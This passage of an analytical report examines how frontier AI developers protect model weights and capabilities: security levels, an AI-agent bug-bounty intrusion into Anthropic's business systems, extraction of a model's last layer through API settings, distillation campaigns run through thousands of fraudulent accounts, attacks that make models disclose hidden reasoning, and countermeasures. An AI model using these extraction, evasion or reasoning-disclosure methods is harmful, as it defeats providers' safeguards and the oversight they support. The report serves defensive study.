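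These changes follow the same principles as RAND's recommendations, but they are hard to compare with RAND's benchmarks. Anthropic did not say how many accounts still have access, so outsiders cannot tell whether the number is above or below the caps of 100, 50 and 20. Blocking outgoing traffic by default also differs from physically limiting its volume. An intruder who finds a permitted connection can still use it, and someone with enough control over the network could change the setting.

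The work was expensive. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent three months on the effort, that is 37.5 person-years. Their time would cost more than the $10 million in O'Brien and colleagues' survey question if an engineer costs more than about $267,000 a year, which is likely at a leading AI company. Only part of the effort concerned access to weights, but the comparison suggests why a rater might have thought that $10 million would achieve little. The effort also shows that a company can make substantial changes within months when its leadership is willing to interrupt other work.

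### The October 2026 intrusion

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems, under a programme in which Anthropic invites researchers to test its systems and report what they find. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got into internal business systems within that time. They got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, human resources and IT.

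Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of these systems, but said that the intruders never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It said Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

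Separation is supposed to produce this result. Someone who breaks into a payroll application should find no route to the machines that hold the weights. But the intrusion was a limited test. Cathedral said it kept its access to data to a minimum, whereas a hostile group might have spent months quietly looking for a way further in. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of failing to disclose all of its testing. The episode does show that the business systems were much easier to enter than the software Cathedral had tried first.

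In those systems, Cathedral's agents reached information that a spy would want, including salary and job-offer details, transcripts of meetings, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Salary details could help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach, and some of those people might have legitimate access to the weights. The agents also reached some business contact details and basic account records, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which summarised a *Washington Post* report. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed a fix.

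The messages are a particular problem because research knowledge can be nearly as valuable as weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) defines such insights as the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. They are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and a short chat or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to reveal one. A company can keep its weights on a few machines with a narrow interface, but its researchers could hardly work together if it restricted everything they know as tightly. RAND identified 44 ways to steal such insights and proposed a separate set of five security levels for them.

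Outside suppliers are also difficult to control. RAND's SL2 includes a review of every supplier's security, and SL3 requires any supplier that could access sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings for the *Post*. According to 凤凰网, he called third-party software a difficult problem across the industry but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

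### Why the highest levels take years

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues describe the kind of attacker SL5 is meant to stop as an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. Such an attacker may know about dozens of software flaws that nobody else has found. From SL4 upwards, RAND therefore wants hardware to enforce the important rules at critical points, rather than software alone.

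Much of that hardware does not exist in the required form. Ideally, an AI chip would protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the rest of the computer. It would need its own unforgeable identity, memory that the main processor cannot read, encrypted links to neighbouring chips and protection against physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on protected hardware in the main processor to isolate memory and verify code. They mention a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that removes this dependence, but it is far from being a product deployed across data centres. *AI Security Priorities* likewise proposes purpose-built, tamper-proof hardware for settings such as sensitive national security work, where today's confidential computing is not strong enough.

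AI companies cannot speed this up by themselves, because most of them buy their chips. Chipmakers need years to develop security features, and a customer that asks for one after the design is settled has to wait for a later generation. Secure buildings also take time. The draft standard calls for rooms built to US government rules for handling the most sensitive intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals and no wireless devices. Retrofitting an existing data centre would be difficult, so a company has to decide before it builds. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so. Raters in the 2025 survey were asked about progress within two years.

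Some engineering problems remain unsolved even in theory. Thiergart and colleagues want each weight enclave to stay within one building and any large transfer between enclaves to travel on encrypted disks. They acknowledge that this rule may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites, because the sites continuously exchange huge amounts of data. They are unsure whether any long-distance connection can be made safe enough to relax the rule.

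The isolated network in the draft also has no connection to the public internet. It is designed for training models and using them inside the company, particularly for automated AI research, so it cannot serve customers. RAND hoped that engineers would develop a device like the hardware security modules that banks use, which perform calculations with a secret key without revealing it. An equivalent for AI would hold a model's weights and return only answers. Until one exists, a company that sells access to its best model has to keep a copy outside the isolated network, where protection is weaker.

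## What can be copied through the public interface?

Even when a company keeps its model's weights secret, every answer the model gives the public reveals something about it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between copying a model so exactly that the copy behaves the same on every possible input and building a model that does about as well as the original on some kind of task, such as writing code. Both are feasible for small models. For large language models, researchers have achieved only a small part of the first, while the second is a common way to train models.

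### Why a few answers fix a simple model

In 2016, companies such as Amazon and BigML sold access to machine-learning models that were tiny by today's standards. Some of them did little more than weighted addition. Suppose a bank's model takes ten facts about a loan applicant, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + b

A customer who submits an applicant knows the ten x values and receives the score. Each answer therefore gives one equation in eleven unknowns, the ten weights and the constant, and eleven sufficiently different applicants are enough to solve for them all. The customer then has a copy of the model that will give the same score as the bank's for every future applicant. Services often returned a probability instead of a score, but a standard formula converts one into the other.

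Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated attacks of this general kind on both companies' services. The obvious countermeasure was to return less information. If the bank's model answers only "approve" or "refuse", an attacker learns which side of the line an applicant falls on, but not how far from it. The researchers found that copying from such answers was less effective but could still do harm.

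Recovering the weights of a large language model is difficult because there are billions of them and because the model's output passes through many layers of calculation, so an answer no longer gives a simple equation in the weights. Carlini and colleagues list further obstacles. The most successful earlier methods measured the effect of very small changes to an input, but text comes in whole tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed slightly. Language models also contain components that those methods cannot handle, and their APIs return rounded numbers. Theoretical work has therefore concentrated on much simpler cases. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), for example, studies a family that includes hidden Markov models, a type of language model that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1951.

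### One layer of a commercial model

Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of some commercial language models. Before producing each token, a model computes a list of numbers that represents its internal state. The last layer multiplies this list by a large table of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and these scores are then converted into probabilities. The length of the list, called the model's width, tends to rise with the model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

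The researchers tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They found the width of all five, which OpenAI confirmed, and recovered the whole last layer of two.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
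| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The recovered layers were nearly identical to the real ones, apart from differences that cannot be detected from the model's answers alone. Many versions of the last layer would produce the same answers if the rest of the model changed to compensate.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In Meta's open-weight LLaMA models, with their 32,000-token vocabulary, it makes up about 1.9% of the 7-billion-weight version and 0.4% of the 65-billion-weight version. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to copy more than one layer, and no immediate practical use for the one they had copied. Their result mattered because they were the first to extract precise information about the weights of a deployed model of this type through its public interface.

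The leak came from two optional API settings. One, called logit bias, let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, for example to keep answers in a fixed format. The other, called logprobs, returned the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent the extraction or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues describe the changes only as similar to the defences they suggest, each of which takes something away from customers:

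- Removing logit bias altogether would break the products that rely on it.
- A list of forbidden tokens would replace some of its uses.
- Adding random noise to the probabilities would make them less useful to everyone.
- Limiting logit-bias requests for each prompt would require a record of all customers' requests, which creates a privacy risk.
- Refusing requests that use both settings at once would leave each available separately.

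Refusing the combination is probably the least disruptive of these, but it would raise the copier's cost only about tenfold. An increase from $4 to $40 for ada's last layer would deter few people, though an increase from $8,000 to $80,000 might deter some.

This is the clearest published case of a successful interface change. The provider could identify the settings responsible, many customers could do without them, and researchers could test whether the change had worked. The timing also mattered, because another group independently found the same weakness at about the same time. But the companies were protecting information that had little immediate value to a thief. Carlini and colleagues ask whether this kind of extraction is a greater threat than distillation, which needs neither setting.

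### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, a developer sends a teacher model many requests, stores the answers, and trains a student model on them. The student is usually a working language model already. For each stored answer, the training software calculates how probable the student would have found every token the teacher wrote, and then adjusts the student's weights to make those tokens more probable. If the teacher answered request x with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces

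loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the student's probability for each token, given the request and the tokens before it. The loss would reach zero only if the student were certain to write the teacher's answer word for word. With enough varied examples, the student also improves on requests that were not among them, because it has learned general habits such as how to divide up a problem or when to check a result.

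Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight models. OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers. The training is the same whether or not the original model's owner has agreed to it.

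The student does not acquire the teacher's weights, and it may have a different size and design. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, the student's capability depends partly on how many answers the copier can collect and how much computing power is available for training. The copier can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask. The student may lack the teacher's safety measures, because a copier who collects only helpful answers gives it no examples of refusal.

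Distillation can take many requests. The three campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026 involved more than 16 million exchanges, none of which needed to reveal anything secret. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a mathematical proof, which a researcher may want for a paper and a copier may want for training a rival model. Leaving out steps would harm both. A provider can stop returning probabilities and still have a product, but it has to return answers because customers pay for them.

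Copiers can use a teacher's judgements, as well as its solutions, to train a student. According to Anthropic, the copiers in one of the campaigns had Claude grade answers against set criteria. A grade may be only a few characters long, so limiting the length or detail of answers would do little to prevent this kind of copying.

### What hiding the reasoning gains

Providers can still withhold the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. A bug fix may be three lines long, while the trace behind it includes the search for the bug, the failed attempts and the tests. A student model can learn much more from the trace than from the three lines. Most leading providers therefore show customers a summary of the reasoning instead. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is probably why Google began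 hiding the traces of its Gemini models, which some early academic research on reasoning had used.

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, which reports a test of how much a model is protected by showing summaries of its reasoning instead of the full traces. Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source software. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 (2026), who covered the results for a Chinese financial news site in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

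The student trained on summaries therefore failed about 44% more tasks than the student trained on full traces, but it still solved almost 90% as many. How much of the benefit of copying was lost by using summaries depends on how well the student performed before training, which 许 does not report. Training on summaries would have given more than half of the improvement that full traces gave if the student had initially solved 60% of the tasks, but only about a sixth if it had solved 70%.

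OpenAI published a similar experiment the following month, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trained two copies of the same student on the work of a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra, one copy with full traces and the other with summaries. Both then had a light round of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) gives the students' scores on two cybersecurity tests, with the largest allowance for reasoning:

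| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Full traces were better in all four comparisons. On SEC-bench Pro, however, the student trained on summaries went from about a ninth of the full-trace student's score to four-fifths of it. The order reversed when OpenAI limited reasoning to about 16,000 tokens instead of 520,000. The student trained on summaries then scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the full-trace student 13.6%, perhaps because full traces had taught that student to reason for longer than the limit allowed.

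Javaheri and colleagues at Oxford and Tübingen reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They tested students of up to 3 billion weights on mathematics, with teachers that included smaller commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Students that learned from full traces did better immediately after distillation, but after further reinforcement learning, students that had learned from material based on the public summaries performed about as well. The researchers suggest that distillation mainly widens the range of problems a student can solve at least occasionally, and that reinforcement learning then makes it solve them reliably. An approximate account of the reasoning may be enough for the distillation step.

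These results do not necessarily conflict. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, and its students worked on long programming tasks that may depend more on detail than school and university mathematics does. Javaheri and colleagues could not afford to test larger students, and real copiers would probably train much larger ones. The two companies also have an interest in showing that a defence they already use is worthwhile. Together, the experiments suggest that hiding the reasoning makes a copy worse at first and more expensive to improve, but not that it prevents a well-funded competitor from making a useful one.

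Hiding a model's reasoning also helps only if attackers can't get the model to disclose it. In OpenAI's internal tests, an attacking model tried to get other models to disclose their reasoning about an earlier question. It succeeded 54.0% of the time against the original safeguards of GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against those of GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. So a provider can greatly improve this part of the interface quickly, at least against the attacks it knows how to test.

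Some of that improvement burdens honest developers. In GPT-6.2, if an application changes an earlier part of a conversation, the API discards the reasoning that followed. Many applications do this for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long history. The model then has to redo its reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can lower the quality of the answer. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI did not say how often its new defences block legitimate requests.

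Users also lose a way to check the model's work. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, argue that brief summaries leave out information people need to follow and verify an answer. They propose rewording traces to keep that information while making them less useful for training. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that for people who run AI agents, traces are often the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders, though they are not always reliable. An operator who sees only a summary may notice too late to prevent a destructive action.

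### Answers that teach less

Some researchers have tried to keep the reasoning visible but make it a poor lesson. The best-known method comes from Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. A language model normally chooses each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated. Antidistillation sampling also takes into account how much a student would suffer from learning each token, which it estimates with a stand-in student. In simplified form, the method chooses tokens according to

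score = log p(token) + λ × estimated harm to the student

where p is the teacher's own probability and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the teacher writes normally. As λ rises, it more often picks tokens that teach badly, and some of these are also worse choices for the answer.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. They compared it with making the teacher's choice of words more random, which also harms both teacher and student. For the same loss of accuracy in the teacher, antidistillation sampling harmed the student much more. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, found that on GSM8K the method reduced the student's accuracy by about 40%, but also reduced the teacher's by about 20%.

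If a provider made its best model a fifth less accurate to hinder copying, every paying customer would bear the loss, though only a few of them are copying the model. The provider might do as well to sell last year's model. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss of accuracy would probably rule the defence out, since customers could move to a competitor.

They also found that the protection did not last at settings that reduced the teacher's performance by 10% and 30%, because the students caught up almost completely after reinforcement learning. The damage persisted only at a setting that reduced the teacher's performance by 86%, when the student was in effect learning from a very bad teacher. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah and colleagues, 2026) reports that copiers may also adapt by training students to concentrate on the most valuable examples, which recovered substantially more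 ability than the usual tests suggest. Under this tougher test, a defence that combined the teacher with a stand-in student did nearly as well as defences that needed much more compute. That would make it easier to deploy, but the paper still concludes that strong distillation "remains difficult to stop".

A copier who recognises altered answers might throw them away and keep the rest. Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, therefore account for this risk when designing alterations. The types of answer that customers value most may leave little room for alteration. An essay can make the same point in many ways, but a program has to run and a proof has to be correct, so a provider cannot change much in either without damaging it.

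### Marks that a student inherits

A provider can also mark its model's answers so that it can later recognise a student model trained on them. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewrite the teacher model's reasoning both to make it less useful for training and to leave a signature in any student that trains on it.

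Marks of this kind can be statistical. Suppose that wherever two phrasings are equally good, the teacher uses a secretly chosen one 55% of the time instead of 50%. No reader would notice, because 55 times in 100 is well within what chance produces. But a student that has only partly learned the preference, and uses that phrasing 52% of the time, would use it about 5,200 times in 10,000. Without the mark, the expected count would be 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so an excess of 200 would be very unlikely.

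Marking can affect ordinary users much less than degrading the answers does, because a small preference between equally good phrasings doesn't change what the answers mean. But it also helps the provider less, because the provider can test for the mark only after the student has learned from the answers, and needs enough of the student's output to do so. Javaheri and colleagues point out that subtle patterns in text often disappear when someone rephrases it. A positive result may also need further investigation, because a developer who trained on web pages could pick up a weak version of the mark from AI-written text published there, without ever having used the teacher's API.

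Even a reliable watermark would give the provider only evidence of copying. That evidence may help in a lawsuit or help a government decide on sanctions, but the provider still could not withdraw a student model whose weights anyone can already download.

### Treating some requests differently

Summaries, altered answers and marks affect both honest customers and copiers. Providers can sometimes avoid this by restricting a particular subject. Javaheri and colleagues consider the safeguards that stop Claude Fable 5 from answering many cybersecurity questions a sensible example. Those safeguards reportedly frustrated a rival that wanted to use Fable to improve its own model's cyber skills, which gives some support to Google DeepMind's suggestion that refusals can limit what a student model learns. Turning away some honest users may be acceptable where the ability is dangerous, but a provider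 could hardly refuse ordinary programming or mathematics, which make up much of what both customers and copiers want.

For those subjects, the provider would have to distinguish customers by their behaviour. Javaheri and colleagues therefore recommend defences that examine groups of related requests, preferably in real time instead of after a campaign. The provider has to know which requests belong together, but copiers can spread theirs across many accounts and locations.

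## Why did account controls not stop large-scale copying, and what has slowed it?

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the leading American providers generally forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. They enforce these rules by refusing to open some accounts and closing others. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused several Chinese AI companies of evading the rules with networks of accounts under false names.

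### The campaigns of 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had conducted more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies used resellers, which open many accounts and sell access to them. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

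Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google counted over 100,000 requests in a single campaign against Gemini, and OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models. In April, a White House memo quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, alleged a deliberate campaign using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba as well, according to Ofonagoro (2026), *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

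The numbers grew again in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes campaigns since February to seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. These totals cover different periods, so the table also includes a daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
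| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

On an average day in July, DeepSeek conducted more than five times as many exchanges as Anthropic had reported for DeepSeek's entire campaign in February. Some of this growth may reflect better detection. Some also came from a new practice in which Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, gave the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. The totals therefore probably include exchanges that served a customer but were never used to train a model.

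Of the other two companies, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect customers' exchanges for training.

The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the US government's own account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) had been copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

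Five of the six names also appear in Anthropic's report, but some details in the advisory are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. It also says Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic describes only an attempt by Zhipu to do so. These discrepancies are a reason to treat the advisory's lists with caution, but they don't undermine its main accusation.

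OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, described a campaign against its own models. The earliest activity OpenAI found dated from the first week of July, and the operators were after the reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. They obtained it by manipulating the kind of interactions any customer is allowed to have with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption, compromising a database or getting direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

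Nearly all the public evidence comes from the accusers. Anthropic says it identified the companies in February with high confidence, using network addresses, payment and timing patterns, and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, it says, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check those records. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the accused companies and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China.

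### Why rules for single accounts failed

A provider can cap how much an account may use and ban it for suspicious behaviour, but neither works well if a copier spreads its requests across enough accounts. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six requests per account per day. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or up to about 860 each. A programmer running coding agents could match even that heavy use, because an agent may call the model hundreds of times in one long task. These figures are averages, and some accounts probably stood out, but a cap low enough to stop Moonshot's relay would have made the API useless to almost every honest developer.

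The requests also looked ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and support every conclusion with full reasoning, which any business might send. It becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The relayed requests were even harder to recognise, since they were written by real people who had their own purposes and thought they were using a Chinese model.

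Bans had little lasting effect because the copiers had more accounts ready. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, writes that others took the place of banned accounts within hours. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, of nearly 5,000, the traffic quickly moved to the second. How much a ban costs the copier depends mainly on how soon it comes:

accounts needed = exchanges wanted ÷ (exchanges per account per day × days before the ban)

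Suppose a copier wants 150 million exchanges and each account sends 860 a day. The copier needs about 5,800 accounts if each lasts 30 days, but about 2 million if each lasts two hours. It could need fewer short-lived accounts by sending more exchanges from each one, but a new account that immediately runs at its limit is one of the warning signs that the NSA, CISA and FBI tell companies to look for.

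The number of accounts a provider bans is therefore a poor measure of success. OpenAI bans thousands of linked accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 新智元 about OpenAI's November report. A high figure could mean that OpenAI is catching most of the copiers' accounts or that copiers can replace them cheaply.

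Copiers also divide their requests among several companies, so each company sees only part of the campaign. The same model may be available from its developer, from cloud providers and from aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one service. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory describes traffic that automatically switches to another route when one is blocked, and aggregators that remove information about the original user. Some copying doesn't require an account with the developer. SenseTime, for example, bought transcripts.

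Anthropic's regional ban may have made copying easier to hide. People in China who want to use Claude for ordinary purposes also go through resellers, whose networks mix their requests with the copiers'. A provider that shuts down such a network cuts off both groups. The ordinary users are also breaking the provider's rules, but most of them are not training a rival model.

Detection improved when providers stopped judging accounts one at a time. Anthropic looks for signs that accounts belong together, such as shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, and tries to attribute them to an organisation so that it can act against all of them at once. 新智元 reports that OpenAI also bans whole networks of accounts. Copiers lose more each time they are caught this way, but mistakes also do more harm to honest users. If a provider wrongly linked a small company to a reseller, it could close every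 account the company has.

Grouping accounts within one provider still misses activity on other services. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills after Anthropic's safeguards got in the way, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. The three agencies recommend that model developers, cloud providers and aggregators compare their records, and Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud platforms and the authorities.

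### Anthropic's three layers

In October, Anthropic published the defences it had built against these campaigns. The defences focus on Claude's reasoning. 许 describes the three layers in detail.

The first layer limits how anyone can reuse reasoning that Claude has already produced. The API gives developers this reasoning in encrypted form, and they send it back with the next request so that Claude can continue where it left off. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that the API now checks whether the earlier part of the conversation has changed. If it has, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to continue without the reasoning. The rule first applied to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. It applies to all accounts on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

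Anthropic also prevents older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. On several recent models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. This partly addresses the problem of replacement accounts, because a copier whose account has been closed can no longer simply move its collected reasoning to a new one. The same restriction protects honest users who share a transcript without realising that the encrypted part contains private information.

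The second layer is a two-stage filter that blocks attempts to make Claude disclose its reasoning. It wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests, which 许 reports is close to the performance of Anthropic's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Filtering these requests may be easier in one respect, because few customers have an ordinary reason to ask for a model's hidden reasoning, while a biology filter has to separate dangerous research from medical research on the same organism. According to O’Shei, OpenAI has added a related check that scans what its models send to outside tools for traces of reasoning.

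The last layer discourages repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has again charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate under 0.1%. If failed attempts are free, a copier can keep trying new approaches for as long as its accounts last. One lab had sent more than 12,000 test requests to find out which approaches worked. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

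Charging for failed requests is unlikely on its own to deter a large company, since at five cents each, all 12,000 would cost $600. Tighter limits probably matter more, because they slow the search and give Anthropic more time to find the other accounts involved. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after they began.

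### What fell by 90 to 99%

Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new methods have reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measure more exactly as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". The figure therefore covers Claude's reasoning, and copiers may still be collecting large quantities of ordinary answers and summaries. Anthropic's experiment, described earlier, showed that a student model can learn a great deal from summaries.

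Anthropic can also measure only the copying it recognises. If copiers switched to a method that its systems do not detect, the measured amount would fall even if the real amount did not. The fall is large enough that undetected copying is unlikely to explain all of it, and blocking a known method should reduce copying at least for a while. But the copiers had adapted to earlier defences, and Anthropic published its result only six weeks after the first of these restrictions took effect.

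A fall of 90% leaves ten times as much data as a fall of 99%, and either might leave enough to be useful. In February, Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, estimated that the exchanges Anthropic had reported contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. At that length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, and a 99% fall would leave 15 to 38 billion. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens for one stage of training Olmo 3, an open language model. The comparison is rough, because much of each exchange is not reasoning and much of what a copier collects is repetitive.

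Similarly, Anthropic found that distillation can significantly improve programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected. The copiers may therefore have had far more exchanges than they needed, so the first large cut in supply might do little harm to the student model. A better test of the defences would compare models the copiers trained before and after the defences took effect, but outsiders rarely know what went into a rival's training. The comparison would also have to come after any further reinforcement learning, for the reason Javaheri and colleagues gave.

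A successful defence at one company may also move the copying to another. Anthropic acknowledges this and has urged other developers and platforms to build similar protections. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the US think tank IAPS, argues that industry defences are necessary but insufficient. It supports export controls, partly because distillation at scale still takes a lot of computing power.

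### What the defences cost

The new rule on reasoning affects developers who have done nothing wrong. Like OpenAI's similar rule, it affects applications that shorten long conversations. It also affects those that insert reminders for the model or change its tools partway through a task. Their developers may have to rewrite the software that connects to Claude, though Anthropic offers replacements for the most common cases. A developer who isn't ready can let the API discard the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of tokens the model produces, and therefore the bill. Developers who adapt get cheaper and faster requests, because the API can reuse earlier work when a conversation is unchanged.

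Customers now also pay for requests that are wrongly blocked. If blocked requests cost about as much as others, a false positive rate of 0.1% adds at most 0.1% to the typical bill, but false positives are rarely spread evenly. A researcher who studies how models explain themselves may trigger the filter many times, pay each time, and then face the tighter limits meant for repeat offenders.

The company's largest cost is probably lost sales. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away paying distillers, who used trillions of tokens. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, two trillion tokens would have brought in $10 million, as much as the 2025 survey asked experts to imagine spending on this area. Anthropic lost less profit than revenue, because it avoided the cost of serving those requests.

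The copiers were also good customers in the short term, as Anthropic admits, so a provider that did nothing would have kept their money and avoided the cost of building defences. A provider that acts alone risks losing these customers to a competitor. This gives the cheapest or most careless seller of a strong model an advantage that better detection does not remove.

### Should providers alter answers for suspects?

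The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the copier gains less. A good argument for this is that a ban alerts the copier, who may have a replacement account working within hours. A copier who does not notice the altered responses keeps paying for poor training data and may waste a training run on it.

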